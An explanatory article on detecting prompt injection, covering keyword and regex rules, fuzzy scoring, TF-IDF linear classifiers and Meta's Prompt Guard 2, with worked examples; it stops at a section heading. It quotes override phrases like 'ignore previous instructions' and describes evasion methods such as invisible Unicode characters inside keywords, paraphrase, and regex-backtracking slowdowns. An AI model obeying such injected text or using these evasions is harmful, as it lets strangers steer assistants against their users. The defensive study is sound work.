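# Detecting prompt injection with pattern classifiers and Unicode normalisation

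## Prompt injection, detectors and how text is stored

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator (the company or developer who built a product on the model). The term dates from 2022. OWASP, a software security foundation, puts prompt injection first in its widely used list of risks to applications built on language models, under the title *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. A common defence is a detector, a program that labels incoming text as injection or harmless before the model acts on it. Some detectors search for keywords and phrases, others are small trained classifiers, and nearly all of them work on text as a computer stores it. The stored text can differ from what a person reads on a screen, and attackers exploit the difference.

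### Direct and indirect injection

For example, a user might ask an assistant that can read their mailbox to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains a sentence asking any AI system that processes it to mention only this message in its summary. The user didn't write that sentence and may never open the message. If the summary then leaves out the other messages, the stranger has steered the assistant without having any access to it.

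In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives in a web page, email, file or tool result (the data returned when a model calls another program, such as a search engine). In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat box, for instance to make a shop's support bot ignore its operator's rules.

A lopsided summary does little harm, but an injection can do more damage when the assistant has more capabilities. Microsoft (2025) lists some of the worse outcomes, such as the assistant sending the user's private data to the attacker or emailing phishing links to the user's colleagues. Those emails pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. Even a plain text file can carry an injection.

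Such texts are already common on the public web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further databases of internet-facing machines for typical injection phrases. They found 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 as real injections; the rest included tutorials and news articles about the attack. They also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections, in 5,200 trials. The models complied in at most 8% of cases, with the highest rate among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structural markup, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. However, most of these injections are crude (54 templates account for 95% of them), and an attacker who works on one particular target should do better.

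### Why a model has no firm boundary

An application that reads email joins the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of the message into one prompt. Gupta and Tembey (2026) write in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that sources of very different trust become a single sequence of tokens, that the same layers of the model process all of it, and that nothing in the architecture separates data from instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes more bluntly that there is no "data" or "instructions" inside the model, only a next token to predict.

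The comparison in that title shows what a firm boundary would look like. In SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database can never run the input as a command. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes an older parallel in telephone networks, which once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. The fix, which became standard in the 1980s, was to move the control signals to a separate channel.

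A language model has no separate channel for untrusted text, so its instructions and the email it is reading both reach it as ordinary sentences. Developers try to mark the difference by putting delimiters around untrusted text, labelling it, or warning the model in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to obey nothing inside it. One of Microsoft's Spotlighting techniques inserts a special character between all the words of the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it throughout. *LTBD* (2026) trains the markers themselves and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but they don't separate instructions from data as parameterised queries do, because the model can still follow instructions inside the marked text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes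 that delimiters, role labels and warnings create no hard security boundary.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that a model can't perfectly prevent prompt injection if it represents trusted and untrusted text in the same way and lacks an enforced separation of the two. Even if the proof holds, it doesn't establish how rare successful attacks can become or rule out perfect prevention in a different design. With the models in use today, an application that lets untrusted text reach the model takes some risk, and a detector is one way to reduce it.

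### Where the detector sits

The usual arrangement has four steps. First, text arrives from outside. Second, a program cleans it. Cleaning covers every change made before detection: decoding, normalising (rewriting different encodings of the same text in one standard way), and removing or marking characters. Third, the detector scores the cleaned text. Fourth, the application uses the score to decide whether to pass the text to the model, pass it on with a mark, or block it.

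The timing of screening matters. *LivePI* (2026), which tests agents (models that act through tools), has a screening layer that runs before the model receives the prompt and returns a verdict of allow, review or block. According to the paper, checking only the agent's tool calls is too late, because the poisoned prompt may already have influenced the model. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes the same idea for tool results. The program intercepts each result before it enters the model's context (the text given to the model), then blocks it, flags it, or wraps it in a structure that presents it as a quotation.

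In *RAISED* (2026), a small classifier from Meta called Prompt Guard 2 scores every new tool response for safety. If the score falls below 0.5, the program replaces the entire response with a one-line notice that it has omitted data because of a detected injection. Otherwise, the agent receives the response unchanged. If there is a false alarm, the agent therefore loses the whole document, including whatever the user wanted from it.

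Email filters can also screen for prompt injection. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026) announces a feature that quarantines messages identified with high confidence as containing injection content, before any AI workflow can process them. In other products, the detector only reports what it finds. With Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a classifier for developers, the developer's application has to block a flagged prompt or take some other defensive action itself.

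Pattern filters are appealing partly because they run in front of the model and require no change to it, so an operator can add one to a rented model that it cannot inspect. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also describes the added delay from pattern matching as negligible.

A detector in that position has the text and perhaps a label for its source, but usually not the user's request, so it can't determine whether "forward this to accounts" is an attack or the reason the user asked for help. A detector that scores each tool response separately, as in *RAISED*, also lacks the earlier responses. Neither kind has any information about what happens inside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes this criticism of all outside filters, and adds that a filter on the model's answers runs only after the attack has worked. Putting the detector in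 front of the model fixes the timing but doesn't supply the missing information.

So a detector of this kind can at best establish that an injection is present, not whether the model would have obeyed it. Gupta and Tembey gave two open-weight models 2,000 injections each; 800 succeeded on the first, Qwen, and 569 on the second. They then tested five detection methods that use a model's internal signals, scoring each on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation of attacks from harmless text. On Qwen, some methods performed very differently depending on whether the attacks had worked. One method, trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones, scored 0.898 on failed attacks and 0.637 on successful ones. Another, which measures whether the model's attention has drifted from the user's instruction, scored 0.691 on failed attacks and 0.949 on successful ones.

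None of the five methods is a text scanner, so their results don't apply directly to one. But a text scanner is trained in a similar way to the method that did badly on the cases that mattered, and it has no internal signals to use instead. At minimum, a high score for spotting injections doesn't show that a detector catches the dangerous ones.

### Code points, bytes, glyphs and tokens

The text that reaches a detector is a series of numbers, and the word "funding" will do to show how that works.

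Unicode is the standard that gives each character a number, called its code point. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter on the standard's design, gives the number of available code points as 1,114,112. By convention, people write a code point as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal (base 16, with the letters A to F as extra digits). The "f" of "funding" is U+0066, the "u" is U+0075, and the whole word is a sequence of seven code points.

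To store or send the word, a computer turns the code points into bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the usual scheme on the web, uses one to four bytes per code point. Unaccented English letters take one byte each, with the same value as the code point, so "funding" is seven bytes long. Characters with high code points take four bytes.

A glyph is the shape that appears on the screen, and a font supplies it. The standard deals only with characters and leaves their shapes to font makers, so the same "a" looks different in two fonts, and some fonts draw "f" and "i" as one joined shape. Some code points have no shape, including a class of invisible format characters that affect the characters around them.

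In the last step, a model's tokeniser cuts the text into units from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, and replaces each with its number there. Most current tokenisers build the vocabulary by byte pair encoding. This method starts from the 256 possible bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one token, while rare words remain split into several. *Lossless Tokenizer via Byte-level BPE with Tiktoken* (2023) quotes the code of an OpenAI tokeniser of this kind, which splits the text into rough words, turns each word into UTF-8 bytes, and merges the bytes into tokens.

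The tokeniser chooses pieces by frequency, and they can look odd. According to the online guide *Tokenization*, GPT-4 splits "unbelievable" into "un", "belie" and "vable", but treats the word as one token when a space comes before it, as in a normal sentence. Because the method starts from bytes, it can encode any input, even rare characters, as one or more tokens. Together AI notes in its documentation that the same string can yield different token numbers in different model families.

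These layers match closely enough for the plain word "funding" that nobody needs to think about them, but they no longer match if someone puts an invisible character in the middle of the word. Microsoft (2026) found phishing emails that did this to "funding" with the code point U+E0020.

| | "funding" | "funding" with U+E0020 after "fun" |
|---|---|---|
| Glyphs on the screen | funding | funding, on most displays |
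| Code points | 7 | 8 |
| UTF-8 bytes (in hexadecimal) | 66 75 6E 64 69 6E 67 | 66 75 6E F3 A0 80 A0 64 69 6E 67 |
| Tokens | a familiar token, or a familiar run of pieces | possibly "fun", something rare, then "ding" |

A person reads glyphs, a keyword rule compares code points, and a model receives tokens, so the same message can be a different text for each. The recipient of the email reads an offer of funding. A rule that searches for the seven consecutive code points of "funding" finds nothing, because an eighth code point interrupts them. The model receives an unusual token sequence that it may or may not treat as the word. A trained classifier may receive yet another version, because it normally has its own tokeniser, which may split the text differently from the main model's.

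An attacker can also write an entire sentence in characters that most screens don't display, so that a person sees nothing while the model may receive an instruction. Ordinary characters can be hidden too. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in parts of a page that a browser never draws, such as comments and metadata. How the application extracts text from the page determines whether the detector and the model receive those parts.

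One response is to give the detector the text as a person sees it. Microsoft's email filter can take a picture of a message and extract the visible words, which turns the broken word back into "funding". But a sentence in invisible characters would not appear in the picture, and it would still reach any assistant that processes the raw message.

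## Keyword and rule-based detectors

The simplest detectors look for wording from past injections. An operator collects phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and the detector searches each incoming text for them and treats a match as evidence of an attack. Most rule-based detectors add regular expressions to cover variations of a phrase, a fuzzy matcher to catch misspellings, and a score that determines what happens to the text.

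### Phrases and regular expressions

An entry in a phrase list matches only that phrase. A regular expression is a short formula that matches a whole family of texts. The online guide *Input Detection Strategies for Prompt Injection* gives this example:

`ignore (all|previous) (instructions|rules)`

The vertical bar means "or", so the expression matches four phrases. It doesn't match "ignore all previous instructions", because it allows only one word between "ignore" and "instructions". Seven of the ten most widespread templates that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web open with those four words.

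Another expression in the guide is meant to catch attempts to give the model a new identity, but it has the opposite fault of matching harmless text. It looks for "you are" followed by a run of capital letters but also ignores case, so it matches "You are eligible for funding". These are teaching examples and easy to repair, but a long list can contain many such mistakes, and an operator is unlikely to notice them without testing every rule on ordinary text.

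Other rules look for combinations of words. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), a design for chatbots that look up documents before answering, includes keyword-proximity rules, which match when certain words occur near each other. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) describe a larger engine with 93 regular expressions in seven categories, which is part of their defence for models that call outside tools. The engine cleans and decodes the text, then tries every expression on four versions of it, including the original and one with repeated letters collapsed.

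### How a program runs the search

A program can run a regular expression as a finite automaton, a set of numbered states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. For example, `fund(s|ing)` matches "funds" and "funding". The program starts in state 0, and the letters f, u, n and d take it to states 1, 2, 3 and 4. From state 4, an "s" leads straight to a final state, where the program reports a match. An "i" must be followed by an "n" and a "g" to reach a final state. Any other letter ends the attempt.

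In more complicated expressions, the same character can lead from one state to several others. Ken Thompson's 1968 solution keeps a list of every state the automaton could be in and updates the whole list after each character. The program reads the text once, and the work grows at most in proportion to the length of the text times the length of the expression. The alternative is backtracking, in which the program follows one path until it fails, then returns to the last choice and tries another.

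Backtracking is usually fast, but *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* (Cox, 2007) gives an expression that makes it very slow. The expression has a number of optional a's followed by the same number of compulsory ones, and the text has only enough a's for the compulsory part. With three of each, the expression is `a?a?a?aaa` and the text is "aaa". It matches only if the program skips all three optional letters, which a backtracking program tries last. Each optional letter can be used or skipped, so there are up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each additional optional letter doubles that number, and 30 give about a billion. Cox found that Perl needed over sixty seconds for a match of this kind. *Regular Expression Matching* (Cox, 2009) lists Python among the other languages that use backtracking.

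This matters for a detector because strangers write the text it scans. If one rule has this weakness, a crafted message can occupy the detector for minutes while other messages wait. The operator can switch to an automaton-based engine or, failing that, keep the expressions simple and limit the time spent on each text. Daring Fireball's *Russ Cox* (2007), a blog post about the first article, objects that Cox's engine lacks modern features such as backreferences, which let an expression require the same piece of text twice. Rules for injection phrases rarely need those features, so a detector seems to lose little without them. The method also works for more than plain English letters. Chivers's *Optimizing Unicode Regular Expression Evaluation with Previews* describes an automaton-based library that lets the user choose the character encoding.

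An even better method for plain phrases is the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975 in *Efficient string matching*. It finds all the phrases in a single pass, whereas searching for 4,000 phrases one at a time means reading the text 4,000 times. The algorithm arranges the phrases in a tree, so that phrases with the same beginning share a branch, and adds links that show where to continue when the next letter doesn't match.

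Suppose the list contains "refund" and "funding", and the text is "refunding". After six letters the program reports "refund". No phrase on the list continues "refund" with an "i", but its last four letters, "fund", are also the start of "funding". A link leads to that point in the tree, and three letters later the program reports "funding" without going back. The number of moves through the tree doesn't depend on the number of phrases. The method was first used in a library's bibliographic search, which became 5 to 10 times faster.

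Khodayari and colleagues used this algorithm to search their 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases. They built the list by taking known injection phrases and swapping in other verbs and nouns. They rejected trained classifiers because these would have needed too many resources at that scale.

### Fuzzy matching and scores

PyPI's *Lightweight prompt injection detection for LLM applications* describes a small Python package that combines these parts. It publishes the package's weights but no detection rates, so it serves as an example of the design but not as evidence that the design works well.

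The package's fuzzy matcher slides a window along the text and compares each stretch with the phrases on its list, using a standard Python tool called SequenceMatcher. The tool finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then does the same on either side of that run, and adds up the characters in all the runs. If that total is M and the two texts together have T characters, their similarity is 2M/T. The package counts 0.88 or more as a match. If "funding" were on the list, three similar words would come out like this:

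| Compared with "funding" | M | T | 2M/T | Match at 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fundng | 6 | 13 | 0.92 | yes |
| finding | 6 | 14 | 0.86 | no |
| founding | 7 | 15 | 0.93 | yes |

The matcher catches the misspelling and leaves out "finding", but it also accepts "founding", a different word. Raising the threshold to 0.94 would exclude both "founding" and the misspelling. Longer phrases cause fewer of these errors, because one wrong letter changes their similarity less and few harmless phrases are that similar to them.

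Each match then adds points to a total. In version 0.9.0 of the package, an injection phrase adds 2, a foreign-language command to forget adds 3, and an injection phrase in quotation marks adds 3. A total below 2 makes the text "benign", 2 to 4 makes it "suspicious", and 5 or more makes it "high risk". Here is a simplified rule set with those weights:

- the phrase "ignore previous instructions", exact or with a similarity of at least 0.88: 2 points
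- that phrase in quotation marks: 3 more points
- a foreign word for "forget", such as the German "vergiss": 3 points

| Sentence | Matches | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please ignore my previous email about funding. | none | 0 | benign |
| Students should ignore previous instuctions about the funding deadline. | phrase, by fuzzy match | 2 | suspicious |
| Attackers often write "ignore previous instructions" on websites. | phrase, plus quotation marks | 2 + 3 = 5 | high risk |

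In the first sentence, the closest three-word stretch is "ignore my previous", with a similarity of 0.65. The second contains a typo, so an exact search finds nothing. But all 27 characters of the text match characters in the 28-character phrase, so the similarity is 2 × 27 / (27 + 28) = 54/55, or 0.98. An application might pass the first sentence to the model, pass the second but flag it, and block the third.

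All three sentences are harmless. The third gets the worst label because it quotes the phrase, as a news report on the subject would. The rule presumably exists because attackers also put commands in quotation marks, but it matches a journalist's quotation too. PyPI's listing for the later version 0.10.5 no longer includes that rule, so by its published weights the third sentence would score only 2. In the same listing, letters with spaces between them score 3 points instead of 5, and the operator can change both thresholds. People set these numbers by hand, and the scores are not probabilities.

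Other detectors calculate the score differently. *Input Detection Strategies for Prompt Injection* gives regular expressions a weight of 0.3, banned terms 0.2, and a comparison of meaning 0.5. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe an engine that also uses evidence that a text is harmless, and discounts weak signals when the text contains ordinary working words such as "debug" or "explain". It flags a text if the score exceeds 50 out of 100 or if a separate set of word rules classifies the text as an injection.

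### What rules do well

Rules are very fast. The engine with 93 expressions took a median of 0.63 milliseconds per text on a laptop. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had a local language model review doubtful texts, each request took 2.5 seconds on average, several thousand times as long. Fixed rules also always give the same result on the same text, whereas the model's verdicts on individual texts weren't repeatable.

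An operator can also see why a detector flagged an input. The package on PyPI returns a list of the rules that matched, and PromptShield, an open-source scanner, reports the category, severity, line and column of each finding. If a rule causes false alarms, the operator can find and correct it. If a new injection phrase starts to circulate, the operator can add it the same day without collecting examples or training a model.

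Rules are hard to improve on for detecting known text, and Khodayari and colleagues argue that defences can achieve a lot by targeting the few templates behind most of the injections they found. But they searched with a phrase list, so this result covers only injections that a phrase list can find. They acknowledge that their search may miss indirect wording, obfuscated text, other languages and new variants, and they call their count a lower bound.

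### Where ordinary text defeats them

A rule matches specific wording, but a request can be worded in many ways. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes rules as precise on known attack vocabulary but easy to get past with a paraphrase or a synonym. A writer can avoid the rules by accident, and an attacker can do so much more easily on purpose. A sentence that asked an assistant to set aside its earlier guidance would score 0 in the example above. Adding more phrases helps, but nobody can list every way of wording a request. An invisible character inside a keyword can also make a rule miss it, without changing the visible text.

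In Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's test, the engine with 93 expressions flagged 61.05% of 3,479 malicious texts and 6.05% of 1,521 harmless ones. It missed 1,355 attacks. They had also used this collection to develop the system, and many of its texts were variations on one another, so the figures are weak evidence of how the engine would perform on traffic from elsewhere.

Khodayari and colleagues ran into the same limitation. They used phrases to find injections but switched to a trained language model to sort them by technique, because keyword rules are too sensitive to changes in wording.

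A keyword detector needs a separate list for each language, maintained by someone who knows that language. Version 0.9.0 of the PyPI package names ten languages for its injection phrases. Short entries can also flag harmless text. The German sentence "Vergiss nicht, den Förderantrag abzuschicken" means "Don't forget to send off the funding application", but it contains "vergiss" and so scores 3 in the example, enough for the label "suspicious".

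The third common failure is flagging harmless text about prompt injection, such as the tutorials and news articles that turned up in Khodayari and colleagues' search. Only 12,075 of their 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, were real injections, compared with 3,312 of 3,346 in their two databases of internet-facing machines. Part of the difference is probably due to where the matches were found. The researchers accepted every match in a server's response headers, which visitors never see, as real because an article wouldn't appear there. The location of a phrase can therefore be better evidence of an injection than its wording. Google also searched Common Crawl and reported an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them from research papers, educational posts and security articles. How much these errors matter in practice also depends on how rare real attacks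 are in the traffic.

Matching on single keywords can flag text that has nothing to do with injection. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş designed a check for words such as "password", "token" and "secret" in answers, but their system also ran it on the first 100 characters of each input. In one configuration, the check blocked 27 texts, 23 of them harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

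Rules can even react to the wrapper around a text. A second set of rules in the same system flagged 52.66% of the harmless texts. It flagged all 747 harmless texts inside a fixed wrapper that imitated a tool call, but only 54 of the 774 without the wrapper. An operator who tests rules on plain sentences and then applies them to tool traffic could get similar unexpected false alarms.

### Rules as a first layer

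Defenders of rules can reasonably reply that rules shouldn't be used alone. *Input Detection Strategies for Prompt Injection* recommends running the checks that need little compute first, and those that need more only when necessary. The value of this approach depends on which texts go on to the next check.

The guide's sample program stops and reports an injection when a text matches a rule. Only texts that match no rule go on to a second check, which compares meaning. This check can catch attacks that the rules missed, but it never corrects the rules' false alarms, so a security article that quotes a listed phrase stays blocked.

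When Google searched the web for prompt injections, its researchers first looked for known patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives, according to SecurityWeek. The reviewers can clear a security article that only quotes an injection, but they never see a paraphrased injection that doesn't match a pattern. This method suits a survey, which can accept some misses, better than a defence.

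Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş sent every text through both their second rule set and a stage that compared its meaning with 565 reference texts. The later stages cleared 750 of the rules' 801 false alarms and caught 468 attacks the rules had missed, but they also added 127 false alarms and lost 77 correct detections. Overall, the detection rate rose from 83.53% to 94.77%, and the false positive rate fell from 52.66% to 11.70%.

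However, those figures count a text as flagged even if the system only referred it to a person. The system referred 3,424 of the 5,000 texts (68.5%) and blocked 51. Adding the local language model as a reviewer turned 1,492 of the referrals into blocks, including 49 harmless texts, and left 1,932 referrals.

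## Trained text classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples rather than relying on a hand-written list, as a rule-based detector does. A developer collects texts, labels each as injection or harmless, and runs a training program that learns which features go with each label. The classifier then gives each new text a score, which the application compares with a threshold. Most small detectors are either linear classifiers, which add up a learned weight for every word, or fine-tuned encoders, which are small neural networks trained first on ordinary language and then on injections.

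### A linear classifier, step by step

*Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptScreen, a defence built around a linear classifier. It first simplifies the wording, which is different from Unicode normalisation. It puts the text in lower case, replaces emoji with their names, strips punctuation, splits the text into words and keeps only those made of letters. It then drops very common words such as "the" and "about" and reduces the rest to their dictionary forms, so "instructions" becomes "instruction". Depending on the software, the letters-only filter can also remove evidence of an attack by discarding a keyword that contains a digit or an invisible character.

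Next, the program turns the remaining words into numbers by TF-IDF, short for "term frequency, inverse document frequency". The usual formula for a word t in a text d is

tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t))

where tf(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of training texts, and df(t) is the number of training texts that contain the word. A word that occurs in every training text gets ln 1 = 0, because it can't help to tell the texts apart. Rare words get large values. Software libraries use slightly different versions of the formula, and many then rescale each text so that long ones don't get high scores merely for being long.

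A linear support vector machine then multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The resulting score is written w·x + b, where x is the list of TF-IDF values, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The program classifies the text as an injection if the score is above a threshold, normally 0.

Training chooses w and b so that every injection scores at least 1 and every harmless text scores −1 or less. If several choices meet these conditions, it uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Real data rarely separate perfectly, so in practice the training program allows some violations but penalises them.

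Four training texts, already simplified, are enough to do this by hand:

- injection: "ignore previous instruction"
- injection: "ignore instruction mention funding"
- harmless: "funding application deadline"
- harmless: "previous funding report"

With these texts, b comes out at 0.09 and the weights are as follows.

| Word | Texts containing it | ln(N / df) | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
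| instruction | 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| previous | 2 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| mention | 1 | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| funding | 3 | 0.29 | −0.22 |
| application | 1 | 1.39 | −0.37 |
| deadline | 1 | 1.39 | −0.37 |
| report | 1 | 1.39 | −0.81 |

The sentence "Ignore the instructions above about funding" appears in no training text, and a rule for "ignore previous instructions" would miss it. "Ignore" and "instruction" contribute 0.69 × 0.59 = 0.41 each, and "funding" contributes −0.06. With b the score is 0.85, so the classifier flags the sentence.

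"Please ignore my previous email about funding" scores 0.53 and is a false alarm, although the phrase rules gave it 0 points earlier. A threshold of 0.7 would let it through and still catch the other sentence. But "Ignore the previous instructions in the report" scores −0.12 and passes, although it contains the classic phrase almost word for word. The only harmless training text with the word "previous" also contained "report", so training gave "report" a strongly negative weight. Thousands of examples would correct this mistake, but any word that happens to be common in one class of the training data would still count as evidence for that class.

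### How well PromptScreen's classifier did

Rao and colleagues collected 30,937 prompts: 10,136 harmless ones, 18,701 jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model break its own safety rules) and 2,100 prompt injections. They trained on more than 28,000 and kept over 2,000 for testing. A tenth of the attacks are prompt injections in the sense used here, so the results mostly concern jailbreaks.

The linear classifier was compared with ShieldGemma, a Google model that checks prompts against safety guidelines, and with a "cluster" of two existing classifiers, one for toxic language and one for jailbreaks.

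| System | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 4.6% | 2.3% | 35.1% |
| Classifier cluster | 50.6% | 5.5% | 65.0% |
| Linear classifier | 96.5% | 13.0% | 93.4% |

The 96.5% is the share of attacks the classifier blocked, because the paper's metrics treat "harmless" as the positive class. The paper wrongly cites it as proof that the classifier rarely blocks harmless prompts. The classifier blocked about one harmless prompt in eight, which is a lot for a filter that checks every message. ShieldGemma is also a weak baseline, since a prompt can be an injection without breaking any content guideline.

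Rao and colleagues then tested whole pipelines on 1,456 attacks and forwarded whatever got through to an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. With the cluster and a database of known attacks, but no linear classifier, 719 attacks reached the model and 15 succeeded. With the linear classifier added, 51 reached it and none succeeded. The classifier helped, but less than the blocking rates suggest, because the model resisted 98% of the attacks that reached it in the first pipeline. The paper's headline speed-up, from about 450 seconds to 47, also compares whole pipelines, so it doesn't show how fast the linear classifier is alone.

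### A fine-tuned encoder: Prompt Guard 2

A linear classifier of this kind has no information about meaning. If "disregard" never occurred in the training data, it has no weight, however close in meaning it is to "ignore". The classifier also loses word order unless the developer adds short word sequences as features, as PromptScreen does.

An encoder partly avoids both problems. It is a neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the tokens around it. Developers start with an encoder already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. It represents "ignore" and "disregard" similarly, and represents "ignore" differently in "ignore the noise" than in "ignore your instructions". Developers then add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples of injections and harmless text, which is called fine-tuning.

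Meta's Prompt Guard 2, released in April 2025, is an encoder of this type, built on Microsoft's DeBERTa family. It comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for the millions of parameters in the network's layers, excluding the large table that holds a starting representation for every token. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) lists the full sizes as 279 and 71 million parameters.

The tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the network processes them all together, and the output layer produces two raw scores, h for harmless and m for malicious. A standard function called softmax converts them into a probability:

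p = eᵐ / (eʰ + eᵐ)

If h is −1 and m is 2, p is 7.39 / (0.37 + 7.39), or 0.95. In the examples in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a prompt that starts with an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000.

A score of 0.95 from a fine-tuned encoder doesn't reliably mean "95% certain". For a benchmark called *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same DeBERTa model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An operator therefore has to set the threshold by testing the particular model on representative text. F5's *Prompt Guard*, the manual for a gateway component that runs Meta's model, gives 0.5 as the default but uses 0.95 in its sample configuration.

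#### What counts as malicious

The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text containing embedded instructions that a model might follow by accident. Meta dropped this label in Prompt Guard 2 because the objective was too broad to be useful, according to *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the model card for the larger version. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag a text only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work.

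This is a sensible choice for a classifier that never receives the user's request, but it leaves out many indirect injections. The email in the opening example contains an instruction for any AI system to mention only that email in its summary, but no instruction to ignore anything.

#### Texts longer than the window

Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so the application has to split a longer text, score each part, and act on the highest score. Splitting without overlap can cut an injection in two, so F5's component uses overlapping windows, which start 256 tokens apart by default.

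Suppose a web page has 1,200 tokens, with an injection at tokens 500 to 530. Without overlap, the windows cover tokens 1–512, 513–1,024 and 1,025–1,200, and the first boundary splits the injection. With an overlap of 256 tokens, there are four windows, and the second one (257–768) contains the whole injection. Any passage of up to 256 tokens fits in at least one window.

On long documents, the overlap roughly doubles the computation. Each additional window also adds a chance of a false alarm. If 1% of harmless windows triggered false alarms independently, a harmless document with 20 windows would have an 18% chance of being flagged.

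#### The penalty against overconfidence

Training normally minimises cross-entropy loss, which for a harmless text is −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of injection. The loss keeps shrinking as the classifier becomes more certain of the correct labels, so training keeps pushing the scores of harmless texts and injections apart long after the classifier labels every training text correctly. The classifier can overfit to the harmless texts in its training data, and may then treat unfamiliar harmless texts as suspicious.

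Meta added a penalty based on a quantity called energy:

E = −ln(eʰ + eᵐ)

Energy becomes strongly negative when either raw score is large. A classifier can correctly label the same harmless text with different raw scores. With h = 8 and m = −2, p is 0.00005 and the energy is about −8. With h = 3 and m = −3, p is 0.0025 and the energy is about −3. Cross-entropy is slightly lower for the first pair of scores, but a penalty on strongly negative energy for harmless texts favours the second pair, which is almost as accurate and much less extreme.

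Meta doesn't publish its exact formula. The 2020 paper that inspired it, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, calculates the penalty by squaring the amount by which the energy falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of −4, the first pair of scores would get a penalty of 16 and the second would get none. Meta credits this change for most of the improvement over the first Prompt Guard, and says that texts similar to known injections now reliably get the highest scores, even among unfamiliar material.

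#### The changed tokeniser

If someone writes "funding" as "f u n d i n g", a tokeniser produces single letters instead of the usual token. An encoder trained on few such sequences may not recognise the word, although the larger model it protects still may. Invisible characters can split tokens in a similar way.

Meta modified Prompt Guard 2's tokeniser to resist inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. The model card doesn't explain how the modification works, but DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt guard utils.PromptGuard* documents a related fix, a Prompt Guard wrapper that removes spaces which break up larger tokens before scoring the text. Meta publishes no separate test of the new tokeniser, so it's unclear how much of the model's improvement comes from it, or whether it helps against invisible characters.

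#### Meta's figures and outside tests

Meta tested the models on a private collection of attacks and harmless prompts from sources it hadn't used in training. The AUC in this table is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text.

| Model | AUC, English | Detection rate at 1% false positives | AUC, multilingual | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
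| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

AUC alone is a poor guide, as the first two columns show. It rose by only 0.011 between the old model and the new 86M one, while the detection rate at a tolerable number of false alarms more than quadrupled. The times were measured on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Even on that hardware, the larger model takes about 150 times as long as a laptop took to run 93 regular expressions (0.63 milliseconds). The smaller model is faster but weaker outside English, because its base model had no multilingual training.

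Meta's test used private data, so nobody outside the company can repeat it, and it covered only direct jailbreaks. *Prompt Guard 2*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, gives results on three public datasets, and they vary widely. The model caught 97.3% of the attacks in a set named after Gandalf, a game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. It flagged 3.2% of the texts in NotInject, which are harmless but contain words typical of injections. On a dataset from the company deepset, its F1 was 0.235. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. If the model raised no false alarms on that set, it caught only about 13% of the injections. One likely reason is the model's narrow scope, if many of deepset's examples don't explicitly override instructions.

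### LlamaFirewall and the share of each scanner

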